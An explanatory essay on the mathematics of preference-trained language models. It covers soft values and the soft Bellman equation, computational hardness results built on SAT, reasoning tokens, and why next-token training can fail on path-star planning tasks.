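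To find the first token's probabilities, we add up the probabilities of the outputs that begin with it. Those beginning with a total 6/12 + 1/12 = 7/12, which leaves 5/12 for b. The second token's probability is the probability of the whole output divided by that of the first token. After a, the probability of another a is 6/12 divided by 7/12, or 6/7. After b, the probability of another b is 3/12 divided by 5/12, or 3/5. Multiplying the two tokens' probabilities gives the target probability of each output, for instance 7/12 × 6/7 = 6/12 for aa.

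The same procedure works for any distribution and any length. The probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that start with it. The probability of the next token is the probability of the prefix with that token added, divided by the probability of the prefix without it. When we multiply these ratios along an output, everything cancels except the probability of the output.

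The second token's probabilities have to depend on the first token. As in the museum and boat example, a sum of fixed scores for each position can't give the right result. The probability of aa times that of bb would have to equal the probability of ab times that of ba, because both products use the same four scores. But 6 × 3 is 18 and 1 × 2 is 2. Global normalization would not fix this mismatch, because it divides the values for all four outputs by the same number. An autoregressive model can represent these probabilities if its context includes the first token. If its context were too short for that, it would have to give the second token the same probabilities after a and after b, and it would fail for the same reason as the fixed scores.

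The first token's probabilities have to depend on what can follow it, because all of the reward comes at the end and a is no better than b on its own. If they did not depend on the continuations, they would stay at 1/2, as in the reference model. The model would then produce the distribution in the last column, even with the right probabilities for the second token.

| Output | Exponentiated reward | Target probability | Probability if the first token stays at 1/2 |
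|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 6 | 6/12 (0.500) | 3/7 (0.429) |
| ab | 1 | 1/12 (0.083) | 1/14 (0.071) |
| ba | 2 | 2/12 (0.167) | 1/5 (0.200) |
| bb | 3 | 3/12 (0.250) | 3/10 (0.300) |

The mistake lowers the score only slightly here because a and b lead to similar prospects. The target scores 1.099 on the KL-regularized objective, the model without lookahead scores 1.085, and the unchanged reference model scores 0.896.

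### The soft value of a prefix

Let h be the text so far, including the prompt, and t a possible next token. Write r(h, t) for the immediate reward, the part of the output's reward that arrives with that token. If the whole reward comes at the end, r(h, t) is zero for every token but the last. For a β other than 1, we first divide all rewards by β. The formula of Blondel and colleagues, in the version with a reference model, is

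score(h, t) = r(h, t) + soft(h followed by t)

soft(h) = log of the average of exp score(h, t), over next tokens t drawn from the reference model

π(t | h) = p_ref(t | h) × exp(score(h, t) − soft(h))

A finished output has no continuation, so the score of its last token is the reward. The first two lines define each other, but we can solve them by working backwards from the end of the output.

In the two-token example, the last step has scores of 1.79 and 0 after a, and 0.69 and 1.10 after b. The soft value of the prefix a is therefore log((6 + 1)/2) = log 3.5, or 1.25, and that of b is log((2 + 3)/2) = log 2.5, or 0.92. The first token has no immediate reward, so its scores are these soft values. The soft value of the empty output is log((3.5 + 2.5)/2) = log 3, or 1.10. By the third line, the probability of a is 1/2 × 3.5/3 = 7/12, as before.

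This works for longer outputs because the intermediate soft values cancel. If we take the logarithm of the third line and substitute the first, each token contributes its immediate reward, plus the soft value of the prefix after it, minus the soft value of the prefix before it. Adding these contributions along an output leaves the total reward minus the soft value of the prompt, so the output's probability is p_ref times the exponentiated total reward, divided by exp soft(x). This is the globally normalized target, and exp soft(x) is its partition function, which equals 3 in the example.

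The backward calculation is a case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. The ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of a situation to the value of the best available action. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. The soft version replaces the maximum over actions with the logarithm of the average of their exponentiated values. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains that the result is close to the maximum when the values are large. For the prefix a, the two possible rewards are 1.79 and 0, and their plain average is 0.90. With β = 1, the soft value is 1.25. With β = 0.1, it is 1.72 after we multiply by β to return to the original units, which is nearly the maximum.

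A text only gets longer, so a single backward pass is enough to solve the equation. Many other reinforcement learning problems allow an agent to return to an earlier situation, and solving the equation then takes repeated approximation. Blondel and colleagues derive the equation from the chain rule alone.

Soft values matter most when an opening restricts what can follow. In the used-car example, the answer mentions the inspection the car passed in March and omits the one it failed in June. Suppose the reference model opens with the March inspection 80% of the time and mentions June in 10% of the continuations. The other 20% of the time, it opens with the June failure. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it mentions June and 0 if it doesn't, and β is 0.25. Dividing these rewards by β and exponentiating gives 54.6 and 1. The average is 6.36 over continuations of the March opening and 54.6 over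 continuations of the June opening.

The target therefore lowers the probability of the March opening from 80% to 32% and raises the probability of mentioning June after that opening from 10% to 86%. Under the target, 4.5% of all answers are misleading, compared with 72% under the reference model. If a model omitted the soft value of the opening but handled the rest correctly, 11% of its answers would be misleading. If nothing after the March opening could repair it, the target would give that opening a probability of 7%, while the model without the soft value would still give it a probability of 80%.

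In the museum and boat example, by contrast, both openings have the same soft value because the boat can take whichever time the museum doesn't. The first choice therefore needs no correction, but the second must still depend on the first.

The target leaves some probability on misleading answers, because a finite reward can only multiply the reference probability by a positive number. Lowering β to 0.125 reduces their share from 4.5% to 0.09%, but no positive β reduces it to zero. A reward also cannot introduce an output that has zero probability under the reference model. Any local or global model that matches the target exactly will have the same two limits.

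### Easy in one direction, hard in the other

We can also run the formula backwards, from a policy to a reward:

r(h, t) = score(h, t) − soft(h followed by t)

For a given output, a network can compute the scores at all positions in parallel, and each soft value takes one sum over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of V tokens and an output of T tokens, the computation is proportional to V × T. In the example, the first token of aa gets 1.25 − 1.25 = 0 and the second gets 1.79, so we recover the original reward.

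A policy determines the rewards of complete outputs, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how those rewards divide among the tokens. If we add 5 to both scores after the prefix a, the softmax gives the same probabilities as before. But the soft value of a rises by 5, so the formula now assigns −5 to the first a and 5 more than before to the token that follows, and the total is unchanged. This ambiguity matters for any method that reads rewards off individual tokens.

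Building the policy from the reward takes far more computation, because the soft value of the prompt depends on every possible output. The number of terms grows as V^T. A simple conditional random field avoids this growth because many paths lead to the same label, so the algorithm can compute the total from that label once and reuse it. With 45 parts of speech and 20 words, this takes about 20 × 45², or 40,500 terms, although there are about 10^33 tag sequences. Prefixes of a text instead form a tree, as Blondel and colleagues point out, because each prefix has only one history. When the reward can depend on the entire text, the algorithm can't reuse totals across branches.

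A simple reward may still require complicated next-token probabilities. Dai and Du consider scores that involve only pairs of variables. Computing a next-token probability requires summing over the later variables, which links earlier ones that the scores didn't link directly. The probability is therefore generally a complicated function of the whole prefix, and that function changes with the order in which the model produces the variables. Dai and Du say the autoregressive form therefore needs a network "far more flexible" than the scoring function it replaces. They consider language a favourable case, because text has a natural order and large networks can use the whole prefix.

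Nobody carries out the exact conversion for a real language model. A network has to approximate the soft values, and for some rewards even a good approximation may be too hard to compute.

### Approximate scores

Blondel and colleagues prove a bound on the damage from inaccurate scores. Let ε be the largest error in any token's score after any prefix. A token's log-probability is its score minus a normalizing term, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores. If no score is off by more than ε, neither is the normalizing term, so each log-probability is off by at most 2ε. The divergence at one step is an average of such differences and cannot exceed 2ε either. By the chain rule, the divergence over complete outputs is the sum of the average divergences at each step. For outputs of at most T tokens,

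KL(model, target) ≤ 2 × T × ε

The same bound holds with the model and the target swapped. The KL-regularized objective falls short of its maximum by β times this divergence, so by at most 2βTε.

For 100 tokens and an error of 0.1, the bound is 20. A divergence that large would be serious, because a difference of 20 in log-probability is a factor of nearly 500 million in probability. But the bound is loose when errors are small. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, limits the divergence at each step to ε²/2 and the total to T × ε²/2, which is 0.5 in the 100-token example. In the two-token example, the model without lookahead gives a and b equal first scores when they should differ by 0.34. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't affect the policy, so we can count this as an error of 0.17 in each. The bound of Blondel and colleagues is then 0.67, Hoeffding's lemma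 gives a bound of 0.028, and the true divergence is 0.014.

Both bounds use the worst error over all prefixes, including prefixes the model would almost never generate, so a model with very inaccurate scores on a few rare prefixes may still be close to the target. Neither bound helps in obtaining accurate scores, however. The correct score includes the soft value, which is the part that takes a lot of computation.

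Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each position combines information from other positions. In a causal transformer, a position can use only itself and earlier positions. Blondel and colleagues apply an existing approximation theorem to show that, for any positive ε, some causal transformer has every score within ε of its correct value. Together with the bound, this means that causal transformers can come as close to the target as we like.

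The theorem requires the transformer's embedding size, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network, to grow with the vocabulary. Language models in use have embeddings much shorter than their vocabularies, so the theorem doesn't cover them. This does not show that they fail, because the condition used in the proof may not be necessary. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that it is of practical size or that training will find it.

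Blondel and colleagues tested the correspondence on two artificial languages small enough to list every sequence. One had 8 tokens and 4,096 sequences of length 4, and the other had 4 tokens and 65,536 sequences of length 8. For each language, they trained a causal transformer as a locally normalized model and a transformer that reads in both directions as a globally normalized one. The networks had roughly 3,600 or 77,000 parameters. Both kinds of model converged to the same minimum loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. Applying the formula to the global model's scores also gave the scores that the local model had learned.

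When the target put almost all its probability on one sequence, the divergence between the two models still fell to zero, but some of their scores remained far apart. This is harmless because scores of −20 and −40 both correspond to a probability of practically zero.

These experiments support the algebra under very favourable conditions. The training loss was an exact sum over every possible sequence, so the models never had to generalize from a limited sample. They also learned from a known distribution, not from rewards or comparisons. Training on samples from the target doesn't require computing a soft value explicitly, because accurate next-token predictions already reflect how outputs continue. In preference training, developers start with a reward and have no samples from the target.

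Blondel and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that a model which learns to predict the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its whole response. This claim depends on perfect learning. One limitation they list is that the next-token score must both capture the immediate reward and summarize all possible futures, using a network that, unlike a reward model, can use only the tokens so far. They leave open how much harder the next-token score is to learn, and whether reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, would help.

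### Events outside the model's control

The formula assumes that adding a token to a prefix leads to exactly one new prefix. This is true within a single reply, but not when an agent sends a message and waits for a user or a tool to respond, because what comes next then depends partly on chance. In the airline example, reweighting the whole exchange distorted the timetable's probabilities but did not change the agent's choice, because the two departure times were equally likely. In other cases, reweighting changes the agent's choice as well.

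Suppose an agent booking a journey can choose a direct train or a route with a tight connection. The direct train earns a reward of 2. The other route earns 5 if the traveler makes the connection, which happens 20% of the time, and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 1. The reference model picks each route half the time, and β is 1.

If we reweight whole journeys by their exponentiated rewards, the tight connection has a weight of 0.2 × 148.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 30.5 and the direct train has a weight of 7.4, so the agent should choose the tight connection 80% of the time. But the reweighted distribution also assumes that travelers who try the tight connection make it 97% of the time, and the agent can't change the actual chance, which is 20%. With that actual chance, the policy scores 1.00 on the KL-regularized objective, while picking a route at random would score 1.50.

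The mistake is to treat chance like the agent's own future choices. The logarithm of an average exponential is the right summary for tokens that the model will choose later, because the model can shift their probabilities towards good outcomes and pay the divergence penalty for doing so. For events that it can't influence, the right summary is the plain average:

score(h, t) = r(h, t) + average of soft(next situation), over what may actually happen

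This gives the tight connection a score of 1 and the direct train a score of 2. The agent then chooses the tight connection 27% of the time and scores 1.62, the best any policy can achieve.

Levine derives both rules. Reweighting whole sequences of events amounts to assuming that the agent can alter the environment, with a penalty for doing so. One very good outcome can then dominate the calculation even if bad outcomes are far more likely. Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and optimizing only the policy, which gives the rule with the plain average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise attributes risk-seeking policies to inferred events that are more favourable than the real ones. Dai and Du note that the two rules agree if every action has only one possible result. The original formula is therefore correct for a single reply.

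The same bias can enter through training data. Dai and Du give the example of Decision Transformer, a model that learns from recorded behaviour and chooses actions by predicting which ones would accompany a high reward. When outcomes are partly random, it favours actions that happened to precede good luck. In the travel example, if a developer trained an agent only on journeys with a reward of 5, every journey in the training data would have a tight connection.

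With the environment held fixed, the best policy is still a softmax at each step, so next-token probabilities can represent it.

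## When are the required next-token probabilities too hard to compute?

The right next-token probabilities exist for any preference over whole outputs, but a network has to compute them with limited time and parameters. For some preferences, such as the standard example from logic, no network of reasonable size can do this, even though a short program can quickly check a finished output.

### A formula followed by its solution

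A Boolean formula combines variables that are each true (1) or false (0), for instance

(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

The assignment 1101 makes A₁, A₂ and A₄ true and A₃ false. It satisfies the formula because A₁ is true and appears in both brackets. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the formula. Deciding whether any satisfying assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments to try.

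In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) turned SAT into a problem about text by defining a language in which each string is a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. A string of n symbols has weight (1/3)^(n+1) if it is in the language and zero otherwise. These weights are easy to compute, and dividing them by their sum gives a globally normalized model. Given a formula, all its satisfying assignments are equally probable.

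An autoregressive model of this language has to choose the first bit after the formula. To show how hard that is, Lin and colleagues take any formula F and build a slightly larger one, F′, with an extra variable in front. F′ is true if all its variables are false, or if the new variable is true and the others satisfy F. If F has N solutions, F′ has one solution that begins with 0 and N that begin with 1, so the right probability of a 1 after F′ is N/(N + 1). For the formula above, which has 11 solutions, this is 11/12. The probability is 0 only when F has no solution, so computing it correctly for this one token also determines whether F can be satisfied.

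### What training could store in advance

A network might avoid the search if training had already done the computation and stored the results in the network's parameters. Complexity theory has a class of problems that fits this idea.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that one program can solve in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. P/poly is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it also receives a string of advice for each input length. The advice may take unlimited computation to produce, but its length must be polynomial in the input's length, and the same advice must work for all inputs of that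 length. Lin and colleagues liken the advice to trained parameters, which can take enormous computation to find and then have to work for every prompt.

Complexity theorists widely believe that P/poly does not contain NP. Under this assumption, Lin and colleagues prove that no autoregressive model with polynomial size and running time can compute the right next-token probabilities for their language at all lengths. More data or a better training method would not help, because no suitable parameters of polynomial size exist. If the parameters could grow exponentially with length, the model could look up every answer in a table.

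The same assumption rules out some weaker goals. No such model can give positive probability to exactly the valid strings. Nor can it approximate the right probabilities to within a constant factor, which matters because a softmax never returns exactly zero. To show this, Lin and colleagues add to F′ seven free variables that may take any value when the first variable is true. Every solution of F then counts 2⁷ = 128 times, so the right probability of a 0 after F′ is 1 if F has no solution and at most 1/129 if it has any. A model whose probabilities were right to within a factor of 10 would give at least 0.1 in the first case and less than 0.08 in the second, so it would still decide SAT. Adding more free variables rules out any larger constant factor. The proof also covers models that use randomness and are right only two times out of three. It still works if every string has a positive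 weight, as in preference training, where the target gives positive probability to everything the reference model could write.

### Ranking is easier than writing

Lin and colleagues also prove that if an autoregressive model of polynomial size gives positive probability to every valid string, it ranks some invalid string at least as high as a valid one. The valid string in their proof is a long formula that is true under every assignment, followed by one of those assignments, and it has a low probability because it is long. The proof therefore compares answers to different prompts, so the result does not directly apply to preference training, which compares two answers to the same prompt.

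For a single formula, an autoregressive model can easily rank every right answer above every wrong one. Suppose it writes the bits at random and then checks whether they satisfy the formula. It stops with probability 0.99 if they do and 0.01 if they don't. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, and each right answer is 99 times as probable as each wrong one. But the check comes after the bits are written, so if solutions are rare, the model will hardly ever write one.

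Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found this combination in a trained network. They trained a language model with a billion parameters on pairs of routes through a graph, where only one route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start. They scored each route by a constant β times the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original. The Hamiltonian cycle scored higher in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model did not write a correct cycle for any graph. Razin and colleagues also prove that a model can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while making right answers at most exp(δ/β) times as probable as before. If δ/β is 5, that is a factor of 148, which would raise a one-in-a-billion chance to about one in seven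 million. A high score on comparisons is therefore poor evidence that a model can write the outputs it ranks highest.

### When the preference is only about length

The difficulty can also come from the reference model, even if the preference is trivial. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) builds an autoregressive model around a formula with m variables. The model writes m random bits and checks whether they satisfy the formula. It stops if they do, and otherwise writes one of two extra symbols, each with probability 1/2, before stopping.

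With the four-variable formula above, each of the 11 satisfying assignments is an output with probability 1/16. The 5 failing assignments lead to 10 outputs that each have probability 1/32. If a formula has a solution, the most probable output contains one, so finding the most probable output is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) had proved a similar result for an older kind of network and showed that even a good approximation can be hard to find.

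Suppose a user wants outputs of exactly five tokens, counting the stop token, with the same relative probabilities as before. Only the satisfying assignments have this length, and their total probability is 11/16, the number of solutions divided by 2^m. Computing that total exactly therefore means counting the solutions. Pachet and Roy conclude that this calculation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in #P, the class of such counting problems.

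Conditioning the reference model on length is hard, even though length adds up token by token, because when the model stops depends on everything it has written. Pachet and Roy point out that continuing a given opening is easy, while filling a gap before a given ending raises the same problem as fixing the length. Exact conditioning is also easy if a bounded amount of memory can summarize both the constraint and the model's dependence on earlier text. For example, a model whose next token depends only on the last two tokens can be conditioned on an exact length without a search.

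Pachet and Roy suggest that their results explain why language models miss a syllable count by one or settle for a near rhyme. The proofs don't establish that, because they use a model built around a hard formula, and a poem with twelve-syllable lines contains no such formula. Exact conditioning also demands more than a poet using the model needs, since it preserves the original model's relative probabilities for all the lines that fit, and the poet only needs a good one.

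### Where global normalization moves the difficulty

Changing the normalization does not remove the difficulty. An energy-based model can score any string in the language of formulas and solutions, but a fast method for sampling a solution from it would also solve SAT quickly. Lin and colleagues compare four kinds of model, each of which lacks some desirable property.

| Model | Parameters of polynomial size | Fast scoring of a given output | Fast sampling | Sets of outputs it can represent |
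|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, but not all, of those in P |
| Energy-based | Yes | Yes | No | All of those in P, but none that are NP-complete |
| Autoregressive with latent tokens | Yes | No | Yes | All of those in NP |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes | Any |

Latent tokens, such as the reasoning before an answer, are tokens the model writes that don't count as part of the output. An output's probability is then a sum over all the latent token sequences that could have led to it, so sampling is as easy as before, but computing the probability of a given output becomes hard.

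Lin and colleagues use latent tokens to put the solution before the formula. Their model first writes a random assignment as hidden text. It then writes a random formula one bracket at a time, making sure the assignment satisfies each bracket before closing it. Each step is easy to compute. If we delete the assignment, the remaining text is always a formula that has a solution, and any such formula in this form can appear. Under the same assumption about NP, no polynomial-size autoregressive model without latent tokens can produce exactly this set of formulas.

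Hidden text written after the output doesn't change the output's probability. The probabilities of all the hidden texts that could follow an output sum to one, so the output's probability is still the product of the next-token probabilities that the model computed without the hidden text. For the same reason, an explanation written after an answer can't improve that answer.

The reversal works only because the model invents the problem to fit the solution. Normally, a user supplies the formula in the prompt and the model has to reason its way to a solution, which is again the hard problem. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that a transformer cannot solve NP-hard problems with a polynomial number of reasoning tokens unless P equals NP. Computing each token takes time roughly quadratic in the length of the text, so the total time is also polynomial.

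### How much reasoning a problem needs

Reasoning tokens help most with problems that take many successive steps but no exponential search. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the number of successive operations it can perform to produce one token does not grow with the length of the text. It can take more steps by writing a token and reading it back. According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a polynomial number of reasoning tokens extends what transformers can solve from the problems solvable by a class of shallow circuits to all problems solvable in polynomial time.

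The content of a model's reasoning matters as well as its length. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that a model whose reasoning is replaced with filler can be no more accurate than the best shallow circuit. They tested whether small transformers could multiply long sequences of elements from a group of 60 permutations. Models that wrote down the running product solved every length tested, but when that text was erased, their accuracy fell to chance, or 1 in 60. On two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the reasoning of openly available models lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows how accurate a shallow circuit could be on those problems, so this result shows only how much these models rely on their reasoning.

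Tomlinson and colleagues derive minimum lengths for a model's reasoning by assuming that only a fixed amount of information can pass from the earlier text to each new token. The number of reasoning tokens must then grow at least in proportion to the string's length when a model decides whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros, and to the number of links when it decides whether a path connects two points in a network. When they gave such problems to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, it used reasoning tokens roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, and its results were much worse when the token budget was too small. Some problems need fewer tokens. For example, following a chain of references through a text takes about one token per reference, however long the text is. Amiri and colleagues prove minimum lengths for a range of algorithms under a different assumption, that each attention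 unit takes information only from the positions it scores highest.

The amount of reasoning needed also has upper limits. According to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026), a transformer can reproduce any program that runs for t steps and uses s units of memory with a number of tokens proportional to t × s^(1/k), where k can be any fixed whole number. Running the same layers L times before each token can cut the number of tokens by a factor of L, so some of the reasoning need not appear as text.

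Sampled reasoning can also help a model estimate next-token probabilities. If the target gives equal probability to every solution of a problem, the right probability for a token is the fraction of solutions consistent with the text so far that continue with that token. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, study problems where exact counting is too hard but random sampling gives a reliable estimate. A model that samples its reasoning tokens can make such an estimate. If some of these problems have no equally good method without randomness, a model that reasons only through deterministic internal steps can't match it. In an experiment on coloring the points of a graph so that no two neighbors matched, the model with sampled reasoning produced the valid colorings more evenly than the other model, which concentrated on a small subset of them.

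### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Lin and colleagues' theorems are about the worst case as outputs grow longer. They imply that any model of polynomial size must eventually fail on some formulas, but they don't show at what length or how often. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most easily checked properties cause this problem. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (Du, Mei and Eisner, 2023), which shares an author, Eisner, with Lin and colleagues' paper, calls the distributions in these proofs artificial. Du, Mei and Eisner still expect lookahead to help with ordinary language, because people choose their words to achieve something with the whole utterance.

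Random formulas give some idea of typical difficulty. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) describes the case where every bracket has three entries. Formulas with few brackets per variable are easy because they have many solutions, and formulas with many are easy because contradictions show up quickly. The hard ones lie near 4.27 brackets per variable, where about half of all random formulas have a solution. *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks* (Ghio, Dandi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes other random problems with methods from statistical physics. In some ranges, choosing one variable at a time, as an autoregressive model does, is inefficient, while repeatedly revising a complete solution works well. In others, the reverse is true.

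In preference training, the difficulty depends largely on β, the strength of the divergence penalty. Suppose an output earns a reward of 1 if it meets some demanding condition and 0 if it doesn't, and the reference model meets the condition once in a million attempts. With β = 0.25, the exponentiated reward is 54.6 for outputs that meet the condition and 1 for the rest. The correct next-token probabilities depend on the average of this quantity over the possible continuations. About 1,300 sampled continuations are enough to estimate any such average with a standard error of 10% or less, however long the output is. The target is fairly easy to compute, but it meets the condition only about 55 times in a million. With β = 0.05, the exponentiated reward for meeting the condition rises to 485 million, and the target meets the condition 99.8% of the time. Estimating the average for the opening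 of the output with the same accuracy would take about 100 million samples. A network may find a shortcut, but for a condition like SAT there may be none.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a similar result about training. An algorithm that can use the model only by sampling from it needs at least roughly as many samples as the smaller of two quantities: exp(maximum reward / β), and the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any output. In the used-car example, where the honest answer mentions a failed inspection, the second quantity is only 3.4, because the reference model already mentions the failure in more than a quarter of its answers.

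Preferences over plans are the clearest case of whole-output preferences that can resemble SAT. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* notes that many planning problems reduce to SAT, but this only means that a SAT solver could solve them. To show that a planning problem is hard, we need to reduce a known hard problem to it. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the knapsack problem, in which we have to choose items whose weights add up to an exact total. If the weights are prices, this is the problem of spending a travel budget exactly. Checking the sum is easy, but choosing the items is NP-hard. The paper also shows that the difficulty disappears for the model if a verifier tells it after each token whether the text so far can still be completed correctly, though the verifier then has to solve the hard part.

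Even so, many real plans are manageable. The knapsack problem is hard only when the numbers are very large. With 20 activities priced in whole dollars and a $500 budget, a table of about 10,000 entries is enough to find a solution. A timetable for a large school or a program that must meet a detailed specification can be much harder, because many choices interact and an early mistake may not show until near the end.

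Coherence often requires less computation. An image generator can choose the direction of the light once and then keep to it, and an author who has given a character blue eyes only has to remember the color. In both cases, a small amount of memory is enough to maintain the constraint, much as in the easy cases that Pachet and Roy describe.

Honesty seems closer to these cases than to SAT, although nobody has proved it either way. A seller who knows about the failed inspection doesn't need to search through combinations of sentences to find an honest answer. The seller can usually repair a misleading first sentence by adding another, whereas a wrong first bit in a SAT solution may leave no way to finish. Finding out whether a claim is true can be arbitrarily hard, for instance if a user asks whether a large formula has a solution. But if the model can't work it out, "I don't know" is still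 an honest answer.

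## Does next-token training teach a model to look ahead?

Next-token training can teach a model to look ahead, but it sometimes fails even on tasks that take little computation. Blondel and colleagues prove that the training loss is lowest when every next-token probability is correct, and the correct probabilities already reflect how the text can continue. But training adjusts a network in small steps on a finite set of examples, and the network may learn a different rule that fits those examples just as well.

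### A path with one hard step

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a small planning task on which this happens. The task uses a path-star graph, which has a central point with several arms. The prompt lists the links between neighboring points in random order, then gives the center as the start and the far end of one arm as the goal. The model has to write the path from start to goal. In an example from *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024), the center is 4 and the arms are 4-9-1-3, 4-8-2-7 and 4-5-10-6. If the goal is 7, the answer is 4 8 2 7.

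The only hard step is choosing among 9, 8 and 5 after the center. The easiest way to choose is to work backwards from the goal. The link into 7 comes from 2, the one into 2 from 8, and the one into 8 from 4. So the model has to work out the end of the path before it writes the beginning. After it writes 8, the rest needs no planning, because only one link leads onward from each point.

Teacher forcing trains each prediction on the true preceding text, which reveals most of this answer. When the model learns to predict the 2, the 8 is already in its input, so it only needs to look up one link. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, training on the later steps no longer helps it learn to trace an arm.

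Only the first step still requires tracing, and partial progress on it doesn't lower the loss. If one lookup in the chain is wrong, the model ends up at an arbitrary point and does no better than if every lookup were wrong. With ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, there are 100,000 combinations to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under some assumptions about the learner, that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

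Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on up to 200,000 graphs: a small transformer starting from scratch, a larger pretrained transformer (GPT-2 large), and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs and differed only in how the points were numbered and the links ordered. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs with d arms, they found the right path about one time in d, as if they were guessing. When given a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, even if it led away from the goal.

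The models did much better when they had to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal. Each step then takes a single lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. Models writing in reverse still normalize at every step, so local normalization can't have caused the failure.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. Suppose a novel presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. The novelist has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict. A model trained on the finished text can learn to deduce the resolution from what precedes it, without learning how the novelist prepared for it. Bachmann and Nagarajan predict that such a model would write stories with arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings, but acknowledge that this is hard to test.

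### Where the fault lies

Frydenlund repeated the experiment on graphs with two to five arms, using two million graphs and 11 training runs for each number of arms. None of the runs learned the task. Frydenlund then trained the model to predict only the first step, which left no later steps to cheat on, and every run still failed. The cheat therefore hinders learning indirectly, by letting the model predict the other steps without learning the procedure, so that it has to learn the whole procedure from one token.

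How the prompt presents the graph also matters. When Frydenlund kept the links of each arm together and in order, and shuffled only the arms, all 11 runs succeeded with two arms but only one succeeded with five. When the prompt also named the start and goal before the graph, every run succeeded for every number of arms tested. But this change made no difference when the individual links were shuffled. Frydenlund also proves that a transformer can compute the answer in the original version of the task.

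Blondel and colleagues respond to Bachmann and Nagarajan that the loss is sound and the limitation lies in reaching its minimum. On new graphs with five arms, a model that guesses the first step has an average loss of at least log 5, or about 1.61, at that step, while a model that traces the arm can have a loss of zero. On the training graphs, though, a model that has memorized the answers also has almost zero loss, so the training loss can't distinguish memorizing from planning.

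Memorization is only part of the problem. Frydenlund tried training on each graph with more than one goal, which makes memorizing harder. When the links were shuffled and the graphs had three or more arms, the models no longer overfitted but still didn't learn the task. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) therefore leaves open whether teacher forcing can teach the original task to this kind of transformer, even though the transformer can represent the solution.

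### Training that reaches further ahead

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried to remove the cheat by replacing the answer in the model's input with placeholders, so the model had to predict every step from the prompt alone. By Frydenlund's count, this "teacherless" training solved the task in 5 of 15 experiments. In most of the others, the model could not even fit the training graphs. Where Bachmann and Nagarajan tracked the accuracy of individual steps, the later steps improved first, as we would expect if the model was learning to work backwards from the goal.

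*The Factorization Curse* (2024) uses a training objective that isn't tied to left-to-right order and reports 100% accuracy on a version of the task where ordinary training reached 50%. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps teacher forcing but changes the training text so that the model first writes a subgoal, which is a point further along the path. A model that generated its own subgoals could complete the task when there were two arms and paths of length ten.

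A subgoal written in advance works much like reasoning tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite earlier theoretical work showing that some unlearnable tasks become learnable if the training text includes the intermediate steps before the answer. Their own task omits those steps. If a model first wrote the path in reverse as its reasoning and then copied it forwards, no hard step should remain.

Other methods add lookahead inside the network. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small Sudoku. The first empty cell could hold a 1 or a 3, but a later cell can only hold a 3, so the first must be a 1. Before choosing certain tokens, the paper's model feeds its internal state back into itself several times, producing a series of hidden states. Training requires each hidden state to predict one of the next tokens in the correct answer. The hidden states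 can all exchange information, so information about a later cell can change the model's choice for the first one.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The middle column is for a model given extra "pause" tokens, which allow more computation but provide no training signal about the future.

| Task | Ordinary next-token training | With pause tokens | With latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
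| Sudoku, 4×4 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| Sudoku, 9×9 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA (logic questions) | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
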